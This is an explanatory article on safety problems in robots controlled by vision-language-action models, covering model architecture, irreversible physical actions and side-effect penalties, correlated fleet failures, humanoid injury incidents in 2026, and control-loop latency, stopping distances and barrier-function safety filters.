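# Safety problems specific to robots and vision-language-action models

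## Robots controlled by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that maps camera images and a language instruction to robot movements. When someone types or says "clear the table", the network outputs the numbers that control a robot arm. VLA models are the main kind of robot foundation model, a large pretrained model that controls robots across many tasks. They are a form of embodied AI, which senses and acts on the physical world in a continuous loop (some companies prefer the term "physical AI"). Google DeepMind presented the first VLA model, RT-2, in July 2023. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works and describes a field that now ranges from open models, which a researcher can adapt on one consumer graphics card, to proprietary models that clean homes that were not in their training data.

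Robot safety engineering and AI alignment both apply to a robot controlled by a VLA model, because the same network interprets the instruction and moves the arm. For decades, engineers have worked to keep industrial robots from hurting people, mostly by fencing them off or limiting their speed and force. AI researchers study alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what people want, including things they didn't think to specify.

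### From separate modules to one network

Robots traditionally run on several separate programs. A perception module finds the objects in the camera image and estimates where they are. A planning module chooses the order of steps and a path for the arm that avoids obstacles. A control module computes motor commands that keep the arm on that path. Engineers write each module, specify what data passes between them, and can test each one alone.

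The arrangement works well in a factory cell where the same part arrives in the same place. On a dinner table it tends to break. If the perception module has no category for a gravy boat, the planner receives no gravy boat, and the arm may sweep straight through it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the rise of VLA models to this brittleness. Learning did not solve the problem at first either, since researchers trained a new policy for every robot, task and room. (A policy is the rule that chooses the robot's next action from what it observes; in all the systems discussed here the rule is a trained network.)

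RT-2 took a new approach by starting with a model that already linked images to text and training it on web data and robot recordings together, with robot actions written as text tokens. This let the model use what it had learned about objects from the web to control a robot's movements. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, followed in 2024. It was trained on 970,000 recorded episodes from a collection pooled by 21 institutions, and it outperformed a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2.

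The American company Physical Intelligence released π0 the same year, trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Its successor π0.5 carried out long cleaning jobs in unfamiliar homes. π0.7, released in April 2026, folded laundry on a robot body for which its training data included no laundry demonstrations. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes a competition entry built on π0.5, says that model is still a common starting point for fine-tuning more than a year after its release.

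Three other model lines matter in late 2026. NVIDIA gives away the weights of its GR00T models for humanoids; version N1.7 has 3 billion parameters and was trained partly on 20,000 hours of first-person video of people. Figure, an American maker of humanoids, runs its own VLA model, Helix, on its robots. Google DeepMind's line began with *Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025), which presented a VLA model built on the general-purpose Gemini 2.0. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a release that extended the line to controlling whole humanoids. The newest version dates from 10 November, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it the company's most capable VLA model.

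Most recent models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. They are small compared with chatbots because they must respond quickly enough to control a robot. *ScaleVLA* (2026) reports an exception with 552 billion parameters.

Most VLA models for robot arms output a target position for the hand, and a conventional controller still works out how to move the joints to reach it. On a humanoid, the controller must also keep the robot from falling over.

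### One instruction, from camera to motor

A robot facing a table with two plates, a glass and a carving knife might be given the instruction "clear the table". At each step, the model receives one or more camera images, the instruction, and usually the robot's joint positions and gripper state.

The first component, the visual encoder, cuts each image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Developers usually start with an encoder already trained on huge collections of captioned images, so its numbers for a patch of glass are already closely associated with the concept "glass". Several models add a second encoder that is better at capturing shape and position, which matter more than an object's name when the gripper has to close around the stem of a glass.

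Next, the language backbone, a large language model, takes in the image patches and the words of the instruction as one sequence and relates each element to the others. This step draws on general knowledge that the backbone learned from text, along with whatever errors the text contained. For example, the backbone has learned that clearing a table means removing the dishes and leaving the tablecloth, without an engineer writing a rule for it. π0.5 also writes out a short subtask at this point, such as "pick up the plate", before it produces any movement.

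The last component, the action decoder, turns the backbone's output into commands. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of decoder in current use.

A decoder that outputs tokens divides the range of each movement into bins and picks one bin at a time, as a language model picks the next word. If the hand can shift 5 centimetres either way per step and there are 256 bins, each bin is about 0.4 millimetres wide. Developers can reuse the language model unchanged, but producing tokens one after another is slow. The large version of RT-2 produced one to three actions a second and OpenVLA about six.

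**Regression** uses a small added network to output all the numbers at once. Kim and colleagues rebuilt OpenVLA this way in 2025, with some other changes, and raised its output rate 26-fold. Regression can fail when there are two good answers. If half the human demonstrators reached around the left side of the glass and half around the right, a network that must give one best guess can choose a path between the two, which runs into the glass.

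**Flow matching.** The decoder starts from random numbers and pushes them, in a few steps, towards a plausible movement. If $A^{u}$ is the half-formed movement at stage $u$, the network $v_\theta$ predicts a direction and the decoder takes a small step of size $\delta$ along it:

$$A^{u+\delta} = A^{u} + \delta \, v_\theta(A^{u}, o_t, \ell), \qquad u \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } 1,$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation and $\ell$ the instruction. Different random starts can end at the left-hand path or the right-hand one, so the two do not blur together. π0 works this way, needs 73 milliseconds for each round of prediction on a desktop graphics card, and controls robots at up to 50 commands a second. Kadam and Parsa call flow matching the default in frontier systems, though they caution that developers measure speed on different hardware and in different units, so the figures do not rank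 the methods.

Most recent VLA models for manipulation predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements $A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$, from a single observation. The first GR00T model takes about 64 milliseconds to compute a chunk of 16 actions. At 120 actions a second, the chunk lasts about 133 milliseconds, so the model can compute the next chunk before the arm finishes the current one. Chunking also makes movement smoother and small errors less likely to compound.

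The drawback is that the robot acts on an outdated camera image. If a hand reaches for the glass just after the camera frame is captured, the rest of the chunk runs unchanged unless another component intervenes, such as a runtime safety filter that checks each command outside the policy. Newer execution methods compute the next chunk while the current one runs, which removes the pause between chunks, but the robot still commits to some actions in advance. In real-time chunking, for example, the actions due to run before the new chunk is ready stay fixed.

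### What the training rewards

Most VLA models learn by behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to reproduce the actions recorded in human demonstrations. A person steers the robot by remote control through the task many times, and the recordings become the training set $\mathcal{D}$. Li and colleagues write the objective, which training makes as small as possible, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)\right].$$

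Here $\tau$ is one recorded demonstration, $\ell$ is its instruction, $a_t$ is the action the demonstrator took at moment $t$, and $o_{\le t}$ is all the robot's sensor readings up to then. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives that action probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)$. The loss falls as this probability rises, so minimizing it trains the policy to give high probability to the demonstrator's actions. Regression and flow matching measure closeness differently, but they also train the policy to match the recorded movement.

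The formula has no term for the outcome of an action, so whether the table ended up clear or a glass broke affects the loss only through the choice of recordings. An error beside a child's fingers gets the same penalty as an equally improbable action in empty air. Skilled demonstrators seldom get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. A policy that drifts slightly off course soon reaches situations that nobody demonstrated, where its next action is even less reliable.

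A separate weakness is that most VLA models for manipulation receive observations from only the current moment, although the formula allows for the full history. This is partly because longer histories take more compute, and partly because policies that use them tend to rely on cues that correlate with the right action but do not cause it. If a toddler walked behind the robot ten seconds ago, the model's input may contain no sign of the child.

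Reinforcement learning can make training account for the consequences of a robot's actions. It uses a reward, a number that scores what the robot does in a given state, and adjusts the policy to increase that reward. Physical Intelligence applied a method of this kind to a version of its model in late 2025. The company trained the policy on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections, so that it learned to distinguish actions that turned out better than expected from those that turned out worse. On the hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, the robot got through more than twice as much work and failed about half as often. However, Kadam and Parsa report that the usual final step is still further imitation training on the target robot.

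Robot recordings are expensive, so developers also train models in simulation. The training data for the Chinese model Qwen-VLA included 7.2 million simulated trajectories. Simulated plates do not slip exactly as wet plates do, and simulated cameras do not pick up glare from a window. The sim-to-real gap is the resulting difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in the physical world. The larger this gap is, the less reliably safety results from simulation apply to the physical robot.

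### Models that plan and models that move

Public demonstrations often pair a VLA model with a second model, and the two are easy to confuse. In Google DeepMind's system, the second model is Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for embodied reasoning). It accepts text, images, video and audio and outputs text, according to its data sheet, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026). Hansen and Xu explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it talks to people, plans the steps of a job and then hands the movement to a VLA model. If someone asks the robot to clear the table, the planner might write "put the plate in the sink", and the VLA model would convert that instruction into arm positions.

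A written plan is easier to oversee than a VLA model's output. A person or a program can read the plan before anything moves and stop it if it sends the knife to the wrong place. The VLA model outputs a rapid stream of numbers that mean little to a reader. A robot can also move badly while following a sensible plan, for example by knocking over the glass on the way to the plate.

Some general-purpose language models now control robots without acting as VLA models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from October and November 2026, plan a task and then write and run the control code themselves. In the simulated household competition that *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* describes, the entrants gave 14 tasks to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it could solve some that their VLA-based policy could not. VLA models may therefore be one stage in the development of robot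 control. Robots of either design would still have the safety problems that come from having a body.

### Three meanings of "safe"

"Safe" can mean different things for these robots. Action safety means staying within physical limits, such as by not striking a person who reaches across the table or crushing a glass in the gripper. It is the best understood kind of safety in conventional robot engineering, and sensors can measure much of it without identifying the objects.

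Decision safety means choosing actions that are appropriate in context. A robot could pick up a carving knife gently, move it slowly and touch nobody, staying within every physical limit, but still create a danger by setting the knife down in front of a toddler. To avoid this, the system has to recognise both the knife and the child, and understand that the knife could hurt the child.

Human-centred safety means conforming to people's intentions and expectations. For example, one of the plates may belong to someone who has gone to answer the door and means to finish eating. Clearing it away would injure nobody, and another household might even want it done, but it is not what this person asked for. Of the three kinds of safety, this is the closest to what AI researchers call alignment. The behaviour-cloning objective includes none of the three, so a policy trained on it alone can learn them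 only from its demonstrators' habits.

### Where the robots work and how often they succeed

VLA-controlled robots are mostly in trials. Google DeepMind offered the Gemini Robotics 2 VLA model only to early-access partners, but opened the planning model to developers generally. *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, an article in the Italian trade publication Innovation Post, reports more than 100 selected testers, from large industrial automation firms to start-ups. Figure has apparently taken its Figure 03 humanoid to the carmaker BMW, judging by the web address of a June 2026 post that *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) cites. Developers are also building VLA systems for driving, and exploring their use in surgical assistance and elderly care.

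DeepMind published success rates for Gemini Robotics 2, which Innovation Post relays:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Franka Duo arms, two-finger grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Assembling sets of tools | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | Picking objects off a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking objects off a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking objects off the floor | 45.7% |
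| Apollo humanoid, Sharpa hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Closing a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Closing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |

The developer ran these tests itself and reported the results candidly. Humanoid Guide, in *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, interprets them as showing a widening gap between dependable gripper work and fragile work with humanlike hands. Even with grippers, failures add up over a whole job. If each attempt succeeded 74.2% of the time, independently and with no second tries, a robot would clear six objects in a row about one time in six. Second tries help if the system notices the failure, but the planning model ER 2 places a task's progress in the correct one of five bands 57.4% of the time.

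AsyncVLA, a robot navigation system from early 2026, reached its goal among pedestrians without a collision in 85% of trials.

Most of the much higher success rates in circulation come from simulation. Several models score around 98% on LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark that VLA papers report most often. Kadam and Parsa review two studies that altered its scenes. In one, OpenVLA and π0 scored above 90% on the standard version but zero once the researchers moved objects slightly from their training positions, while π0.5 still scored 38% in one group of tasks. In the other, changing the camera angle or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%, and many models largely ignored the instruction. A model that ignores an instruction such as "clear the table" can still score well by repeating a memorised motion if the scene never changes.

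## Physical actions that cannot be undone

A robot that fails to pick up a plate can usually try again, but not if it drops and breaks the plate. A success rate counts both as failures. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching Convergent Robotics, a research lab for physical AI safety, argue that physical AI systems are most dangerous because they act directly on their surroundings, often with irreversible results.

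### What software agents can fall back on

Developers of an AI agent that edits a company's files can run it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no damage. A dry run lists the changes a command would make without making them. An approval gate holds the command until a person accepts it, and a rollback restores the saved version if the result is bad. All four work well because a copy of a file is as good as the original, and a command usually has the same effect after waiting an hour for approval.

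A robot clearing a table has only approximations of a sandbox, a dry run, an approval gate and rollback. Its sandbox is a simulator, with the sim-to-real gap described above. For a dry run, software can predict the arm's path, and some developers use world models, networks that predict what will happen after a planned action, but whether a wet glass will slip is still a guess. An approval gate can hold a written plan for review, but the scene may change while someone reads it, for example if a toddler walks into the kitchen. Rollback requires another physical action, such as putting a plate back, which takes time and can also go wrong, and it cannot restore a broken glass.

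Some digital actions also cannot be undone. If an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, restoring the sender's folder does not reverse the disclosure. Many physical actions, such as moving a chair, are easy to reverse. The difference between digital and physical actions is therefore one of degree. Software developers can make most of an agent's actions reversible fairly easily, but the reversibility of a robot's actions depends on the objects it handles, which its developers do not control.

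### Measuring irreversibility

One way to make the idea precise is to count what an action rules out. A state is a full description of the robot's surroundings at one moment, and an action is irreversible to the extent that it makes states unreachable that the robot could have reached otherwise. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, turned this into a penalty:

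$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after the robot acts, and $s'_t$ is the baseline state that would have followed if the robot had done nothing. $S$ is a set of reference states. $R(x; s)$ measures how easily the robot can get from $x$ to $s$, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Training subtracts $\beta d$ from the reward, where $\beta$ sets how much side effects matter.

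Take a kitchen with ten reference states, four of which need a particular mug in one piece. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all ten. If it knocks the mug to the floor, the reachability of those four falls from 1 to 0, so

$$d = \frac{4 \times (1-0) + 6 \times (1-1)}{10} = 0.4.$$

Moving the mug to the sink incurs no penalty, because the robot can move it back. If a hasty sweep that breaks the mug earns a reward of 1 for clearing the table, and a slower, careful route earns 0.8, the better choice depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the sweep is worth 0.6 after the penalty, so training favours the careful route. With $\beta = 0.25$, the sweep is worth 0.9, so training favours breaking the mug. The designers have to choose $\beta$ themselves, because the formula does not determine it.

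The choice of baseline also affects the robot's incentives. If the penalty compared the present with the state at the start of the job, it would rise when a guest ate the last slice of cake, so the robot would have a reason to guard the cake. Comparing the present with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing removes this incentive, because the guest would have eaten the cake anyway.

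Attainable utility preservation replaces the reference states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, gave an agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real task and penalised actions that changed how well it could pursue them. Leaving out a scaling factor, the penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\, Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \,\big|,$$

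where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the score the agent could expect on goal $i$ after action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. In small grid worlds, even randomly generated goals were enough to prevent most of the side effects tested.

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation differ when an action opens up new options. If a robot picks up the key to a locked medicine cabinet, it loses no reachable states, so relative reachability applies no penalty. Attainable utility preservation uses the absolute value of the change in what the robot can achieve, so it penalizes the new abilities the key provides. This is intentional, because the method is also meant to discourage agents from gathering power they don't need.

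Both methods handle harm to people badly. If the reference states describe only crockery, scalding a child carries no penalty. If four of the ten require the child to be unhurt, a permanent injury carries a penalty of 0.4, the same as for the mug. The pain of a bruise hardly counts, because the bruise heals and the unhurt state stays reachable. Adding more states or goals would not fix this, because the moral weight of an injury doesn't depend on how many options it removes.

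Perception errors can also make the penalty wrong, because the robot computes it from its estimate of the current state. If the robot mistakes a porcelain cup for a plastic one, it predicts that the cup will survive a fall, and the penalty does not discourage dropping it. The penalties can also discourage useful work that is irreversible, such as cracking an egg or slicing a loaf, so someone must still tell the robot which irreversible changes people want.

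### Learning to go back

A robot can also learn from experience whether it can return to its starting state. *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu et al., 2018) trained a forward policy to do the task and, alongside it, a reset policy to return to the starting state. A function, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, estimated how well the reset policy could recover if the robot took action $a$ in state $s$. When the forward policy proposed an action whose estimate fell below a threshold, the system blocked the action and the reset policy took over. In simulated tasks, including inserting a peg and walking near a cliff, this reduced the number of outside resets needed.

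The accuracy of a robot's estimate of whether an action can be undone depends on the robot's experience. To learn that dropping a glass can't be undone, the robot must break a few glasses or generalise correctly from something similar.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, avoided the need for a reset policy by training a network to predict which of two observations came first. The order is obvious when one shows a whole mug and the other shows it broken, which suggests that the change cannot be undone. If the observations show the mug on the left and on the right, and the robot moves it both ways, the network can do no better than chance. The researchers then used these predictions to steer an agent away from irreversible actions, for example in Sokoban, a puzzle where a box pushed into a corner cannot be moved out.

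A test that treats an action as irreversible when the order of events is easy to guess could mislead a robot that learns from demonstrations. People who record demonstrations of clearing a table always carry plates from the table to the sink, so the order is easy to guess even though anyone can carry a plate back.

Much of the later work on reset policies aims to let robots practise without a person resetting the scene after each attempt. Xie and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained agents to recognise states they could not leave and ask a person for help. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, used learned resets so that real robot arms could test policies around the clock with little supervision. These methods save labour, and they work best when mistakes are easy to reverse, such as a block left in the wrong place. As of 2026, the usual imitation loss for VLA models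 still has no term for reachability, that is, whether the robot can return to an earlier state. Alt and colleagues call for new methods to model and control the downstream effects of a robot's actions, such as the release of a hazardous compound that a laboratory robot has made.

### The same mistake in many robots

Copies of a VLA model share the same weights, so if the model misjudges a new kind of glass-lidded pan, every robot running it is likely to make a similar mistake. A software update can also introduce the same error to all of these robots overnight, which seldom happens with human workers.

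If each of 1,000 robots has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a serious mistake on any given day, the fleet averages one mistake a day. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of more than ten on the same day is about one in a hundred million. If a shared fault makes all the robots fail together, the average stays the same, but the fleet has 1,000 mistakes in one day about once every 1,000 days and none on the other days. Hospitals and repair services that cope easily with one mistake a day might not cope with 1,000 at once.

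Failures in real fleets are neither fully shared nor fully independent. The robots see different rooms, and with flow matching even two robots facing the same pan may move differently. Buying robots from several companies may give less protection than it seems to, since developers often fine-tune the same open model. However, shared weights also make it possible to repair every copy with one correction.

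Alt and colleagues point out that delivering that correction may be slow, because shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet could require physical work across many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would make this faster but create security and privacy risks. They also describe a slower kind of irreversibility, in which people redesign workplaces around machines and lose the skills to run those workplaces without them. They compare this to urban planners' difficulty undoing decades of building for cars. This prediction is much more speculative than the point about software updates.

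### Injuries from humanoids in 2026

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at a botanical garden in Urumqi, in north-west China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. There were no clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt.

Accounts differ on who or what controlled the robot. *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (自由時報, Taiwan, 2026) relays Chinese reports that the park's manager was operating it. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) describes a pre-programmed kung-fu routine. Both could be true, since an operator can start a stored routine by remote control. The exact cause has not been established, and neither account describes a learned policy choosing the kick based on camera input.

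A worse injury happened in November 2025 at a science museum in Xiangyang and drew wide attention in August 2026. A Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth and needed three stitches. According to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), the museum said that the operator, who was still in training, had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. A former robot-rental worker told 胡 (2026), in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, that operators need no licence and that a quick learner can pick up the controls in an hour or two.

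In other cases the robot was following a scripted routine, which is far longer than a VLA model's action chunks. NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026) reports that on 21 March a dancing robot in Shaanxi province, believed to be a G1, hit a boy in the face and continued its routine. 自由時報's *又出包！中國機器人表演到一半 突甩男童一巴掌還繼續跳* (2026) adds that it kept dancing for more than ten seconds while staff tried to hold it. The same month, a boy in a Linyi shopping mall crossed a safety cordon and a robot's leg struck him during a martial-arts sequence. The rental company told the press that the robot could not stop the movement in time after receiving a command.

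In February, a humanoid in Chengdu left its preset path and knocked down an elderly person, who suffered soft-tissue bruising. 中国新闻周刊 gives no cause for the deviation. The injury most relevant to learned control also happened in February, when a G1 robot that had fallen hit a man in the nose while trying to get up. A social media post reproduced in ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) blamed a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

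Other cases are harder to classify. In March, a Unitree robot in Macau frightened an elderly woman so badly that she needed hospital treatment. NDTV does not explain how the robot was controlled. In September, Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) described a shop robot in Saratov, Russia, that advanced on a customer and made kicking movements after the customer had pushed it. Programming, contact sensors or a remote operator could each explain its behavior.

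These reports do not give an injury rate. Minor knocks probably go unreported, while a video of a robot kicking a child spreads worldwide. 胡 cites an estimate that China's robot rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026, so injuries could multiply even if each performance became safer.

A robot can also cause serious harm without being humanoid or hitting someone hard. In November 2026, The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) reported that a child in a South Korean restaurant suffered second-degree burns after colliding with a serving robot carrying hot soup.

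The obvious remedies for the performances are barriers, trained operators and a stop button within reach. A pilot scheme in Beijing already provides for safety staff and electronic fences at commercial robot shows. Fences are much less useful for a robot that clears tables, because it has to work within reach of the people sitting there.

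## Control loops too fast for human review

When a robot works within reach of people, something has to stop or redirect its arm if someone's hand gets in the way. A person watching the robot is usually too slow to do this. A VLA model sends commands faster than anyone can read them, and the robot carries out many of them before the model processes another camera image.

### One second of movement from one image

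Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, ran the π0.5 model on a two-armed robot at 50 commands a second (50 Hz). Each action chunk contained 50 commands, so a robot that executes a whole chunk moves for one second without using a new image, and an adult can walk about a metre and a half in that time.

*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) reports that π0 needs 76 milliseconds to generate a chunk of actions, so it cannot compute a new command every 20 milliseconds.

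| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| One command at 50 Hz | 20 ms |
| π0 generating a chunk | 76 ms |
| Local network between robot and computer | 10–20 ms |
| Person responding to a signal they expect | about 250 ms |
| Person responding to something unexpected | often 1,000 ms or more |
| Executing 50 actions at 50 Hz | 1,000 ms |

The human figures are rough, because reaction time varies with the person and the task.

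Developers usually have the model replan before the robot finishes a chunk of actions. In the standard method, which Black and colleagues used as a baseline, the robot executes 25 of the 50 actions and then pauses while the model computes the next chunk from a new image. The robot still moves for half a second based on each image.

If a supervisor took five seconds to approve each half-second chunk, the 240 chunks in two minutes of table clearing would need 20 minutes of review. Every approved movement would also rely on an image at least five seconds old. A stop button removes the need for advance approval, but the robot executes about 12 commands in the time a supervisor takes to respond to an expected signal, and perhaps a whole chunk before they respond to a surprise. The button works better for slow mistakes, such as carrying a plate towards the wrong cupboard.

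### Computing the next chunk while the arm moves

Asynchronous inference removes the pause by overlapping computation with movement, as described earlier. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, worked out how much this shortens the robot's response to a sudden event, such as a child reaching for a glass. Let $T_{\text{infer}}$ be the time from sending an image to receiving new actions, and $T_{\text{exec}}$ the time the robot spends executing actions from each chunk. If the event is equally likely to happen at any moment, the average response times are

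$$\bar{T}_{\text{sync}} = 1.5\,T_{\text{infer}} + 0.5\,T_{\text{exec}}, \qquad \bar{T}_{\text{async}} = T_{\text{infer}} + 0.5\,T_{\text{exec}}.$$

The response is fastest when the child moves just before the camera captures an image, and slowest when the child moves just after. In the slowest case, the robot has to finish the current cycle and then wait for the model to process another image. With $T_{\text{infer}}$ at 90 milliseconds, the formulas give these response times at 50 Hz:

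| Method | Actions executed per image | Average response | Slowest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and compute | 50 | 635 ms | 1,180 ms |
| Pause and compute | 25 | 385 ms | 680 ms |
| Asynchronous | 25 | 340 ms | 590 ms |
| Asynchronous | 5 | 140 ms | 190 ms |

Asynchronous inference alone saves only 45 milliseconds on average. Most of the improvement comes from using a new image every 5 actions instead of every 25. A robot that paused to compute every 5 actions would stand still almost half the time.

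Response time also depends on hardware. Lu and colleagues calculated from measured delays that π0.5, running asynchronously, takes an average of 130 milliseconds to respond on a high-end graphics card and 470 milliseconds on a cheaper one. Their method, FASTER, cut these averages to 112 and 372 milliseconds by finishing the most urgent action first and sending it to the robot while the model refines the rest of the chunk. In a table tennis test, the robot that paused to compute failed to respond to incoming balls at all.

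Frequent replanning can make the arm jerk. If the old chunk of actions goes left around a glass and the new one goes right, switching halfway may produce a violent movement that neither chunk contained. Real-time chunking reduces this by fitting the new chunk to the old one, closely at first and more loosely for later actions. Black and colleagues tested it on six household and workshop tasks and found no loss of throughput when they added 200 milliseconds of delay. However, *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) reports that real-time chunking and related methods did substantially worse at high latency in simulation. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so robustness to delay may not carry over between settings.

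Smooth motion can also conflict with safety. *JEPA-Tuner* warns that some methods that train a model to continue its earlier movement may bias it towards the old path. If a hand has just appeared on that path, the robot needs to abandon the movement.

The true delay varies with network traffic and the graphics card's workload, so the controller has to estimate it (*World Action Models in Real Time*, 2026). Some systems also update their interpretation of the scene more slowly than their movements. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the robot replans at every control step but refreshes its interpretation only 3 to 5 times a second. If each refresh starts from a new image, the interpretation is between a fifth and two-thirds of a second old when the robot uses it.

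Prediction compensates for only part of the delay. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a method called VLASH, which estimates where the robot will be when the next chunk of actions begins. It makes this estimate from the robot's own planned actions, which don't show where a person's hand will be.

### The distance needed to stop

Industrial robot engineers handle reaction time by keeping enough distance to stop. The protective separation distance is the smallest gap between a person and a moving robot at which the robot can still stop before they touch. The international specification ISO/TS 15066 set out the calculation in 2016 for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. For constant speeds, it simplifies to

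$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + d_s + C + Z.$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the time the system takes to detect the person and begin stopping, $T_s$ is the time the robot then needs to stop, and $d_s$ is how far it travels while stopping. $C$ allows for a hand or arm reaching into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and $Z$ allows for errors in measuring where the person and robot are.

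Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1 m/s, and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres before the arm stops. The arm covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it begins braking, and another 0.15 metres if it slows at a steady rate. The minimum gap is 0.89 metres, plus $C$ and $Z$. If these two allowances total 20 centimetres, the arm must start reacting when the person is still 1.09 metres away.

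With the other numbers fixed, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres. The table leaves out $C$ and $Z$ and uses the slowest responses from the timing example above.

| What triggers the stop | Reaction time | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety sensor | 0.10 s | 0.89 m |
| VLA model, new image every 5 actions | 0.19 s | 1.12 m |
| Person expecting the signal | 0.25 s | 1.28 m |
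| Person taken by surprise | 1.00 s | 3.23 m |
| VLA model, whole 50-action chunks with pauses | 1.18 s | 3.70 m |

The last distance is longer than many kitchens. Even a model that responded quickly enough might respond incorrectly, which is another reason to give the job to a separate sensor and controller.

A separation of 0.89 metres is also impractical for a robot that clears plates from in front of seated guests. Slowing the arm to 0.25 m/s, with the same braking strength, cuts its stopping time to 0.075 seconds and the required separation to about 0.31 metres, almost all of which allows for the person's own movement. Engineers can also permit contact and limit its force, but a limit designed for a blunt gripper gives little protection when the gripper holds a carving knife.

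### How a control barrier function changes a command

A runtime safety filter can stop the arm or steer it around an obstacle. Several filters for VLA models use a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from danger and limits how quickly it can move closer.

The designer first chooses a function $h(x)$, where $x$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The function is positive when the state is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The safe set is every state where $h(x) \ge 0$. For a gripper near a glass, $h$ could be the gap between them minus a 5-centimetre margin.

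The next step limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $u$ is the command, $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that command, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that equals zero when $h$ does. A common choice is $\alpha(h) = kh$, with $k$ a positive constant. The gripper may approach quickly when it is far from the glass, but the permitted speed shrinks as the gap closes. At the edge of the safe set, $h$ may not decrease at all. If the robot starts in the safe set and always obeys the condition, it stays there.

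Finally, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the one the VLA model produced:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{VLA}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

If the original command already meets the condition, it passes through unchanged.

Suppose the gripper can move only along a straight line towards a stationary glass, and the VLA model keeps commanding 0.4 m/s. Moving towards the glass at speed $u$ makes $h$ fall at speed $u$, so $\dot{h} = -u$ and the condition becomes $u \le kh$. With $k = 2$ per second, the filter acts as follows:

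| Gap to glass | $h$ | Fastest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 cm | 0.30 m | 0.60 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 25 cm | 0.20 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 15 cm | 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 7 cm | 0.02 m | 0.04 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

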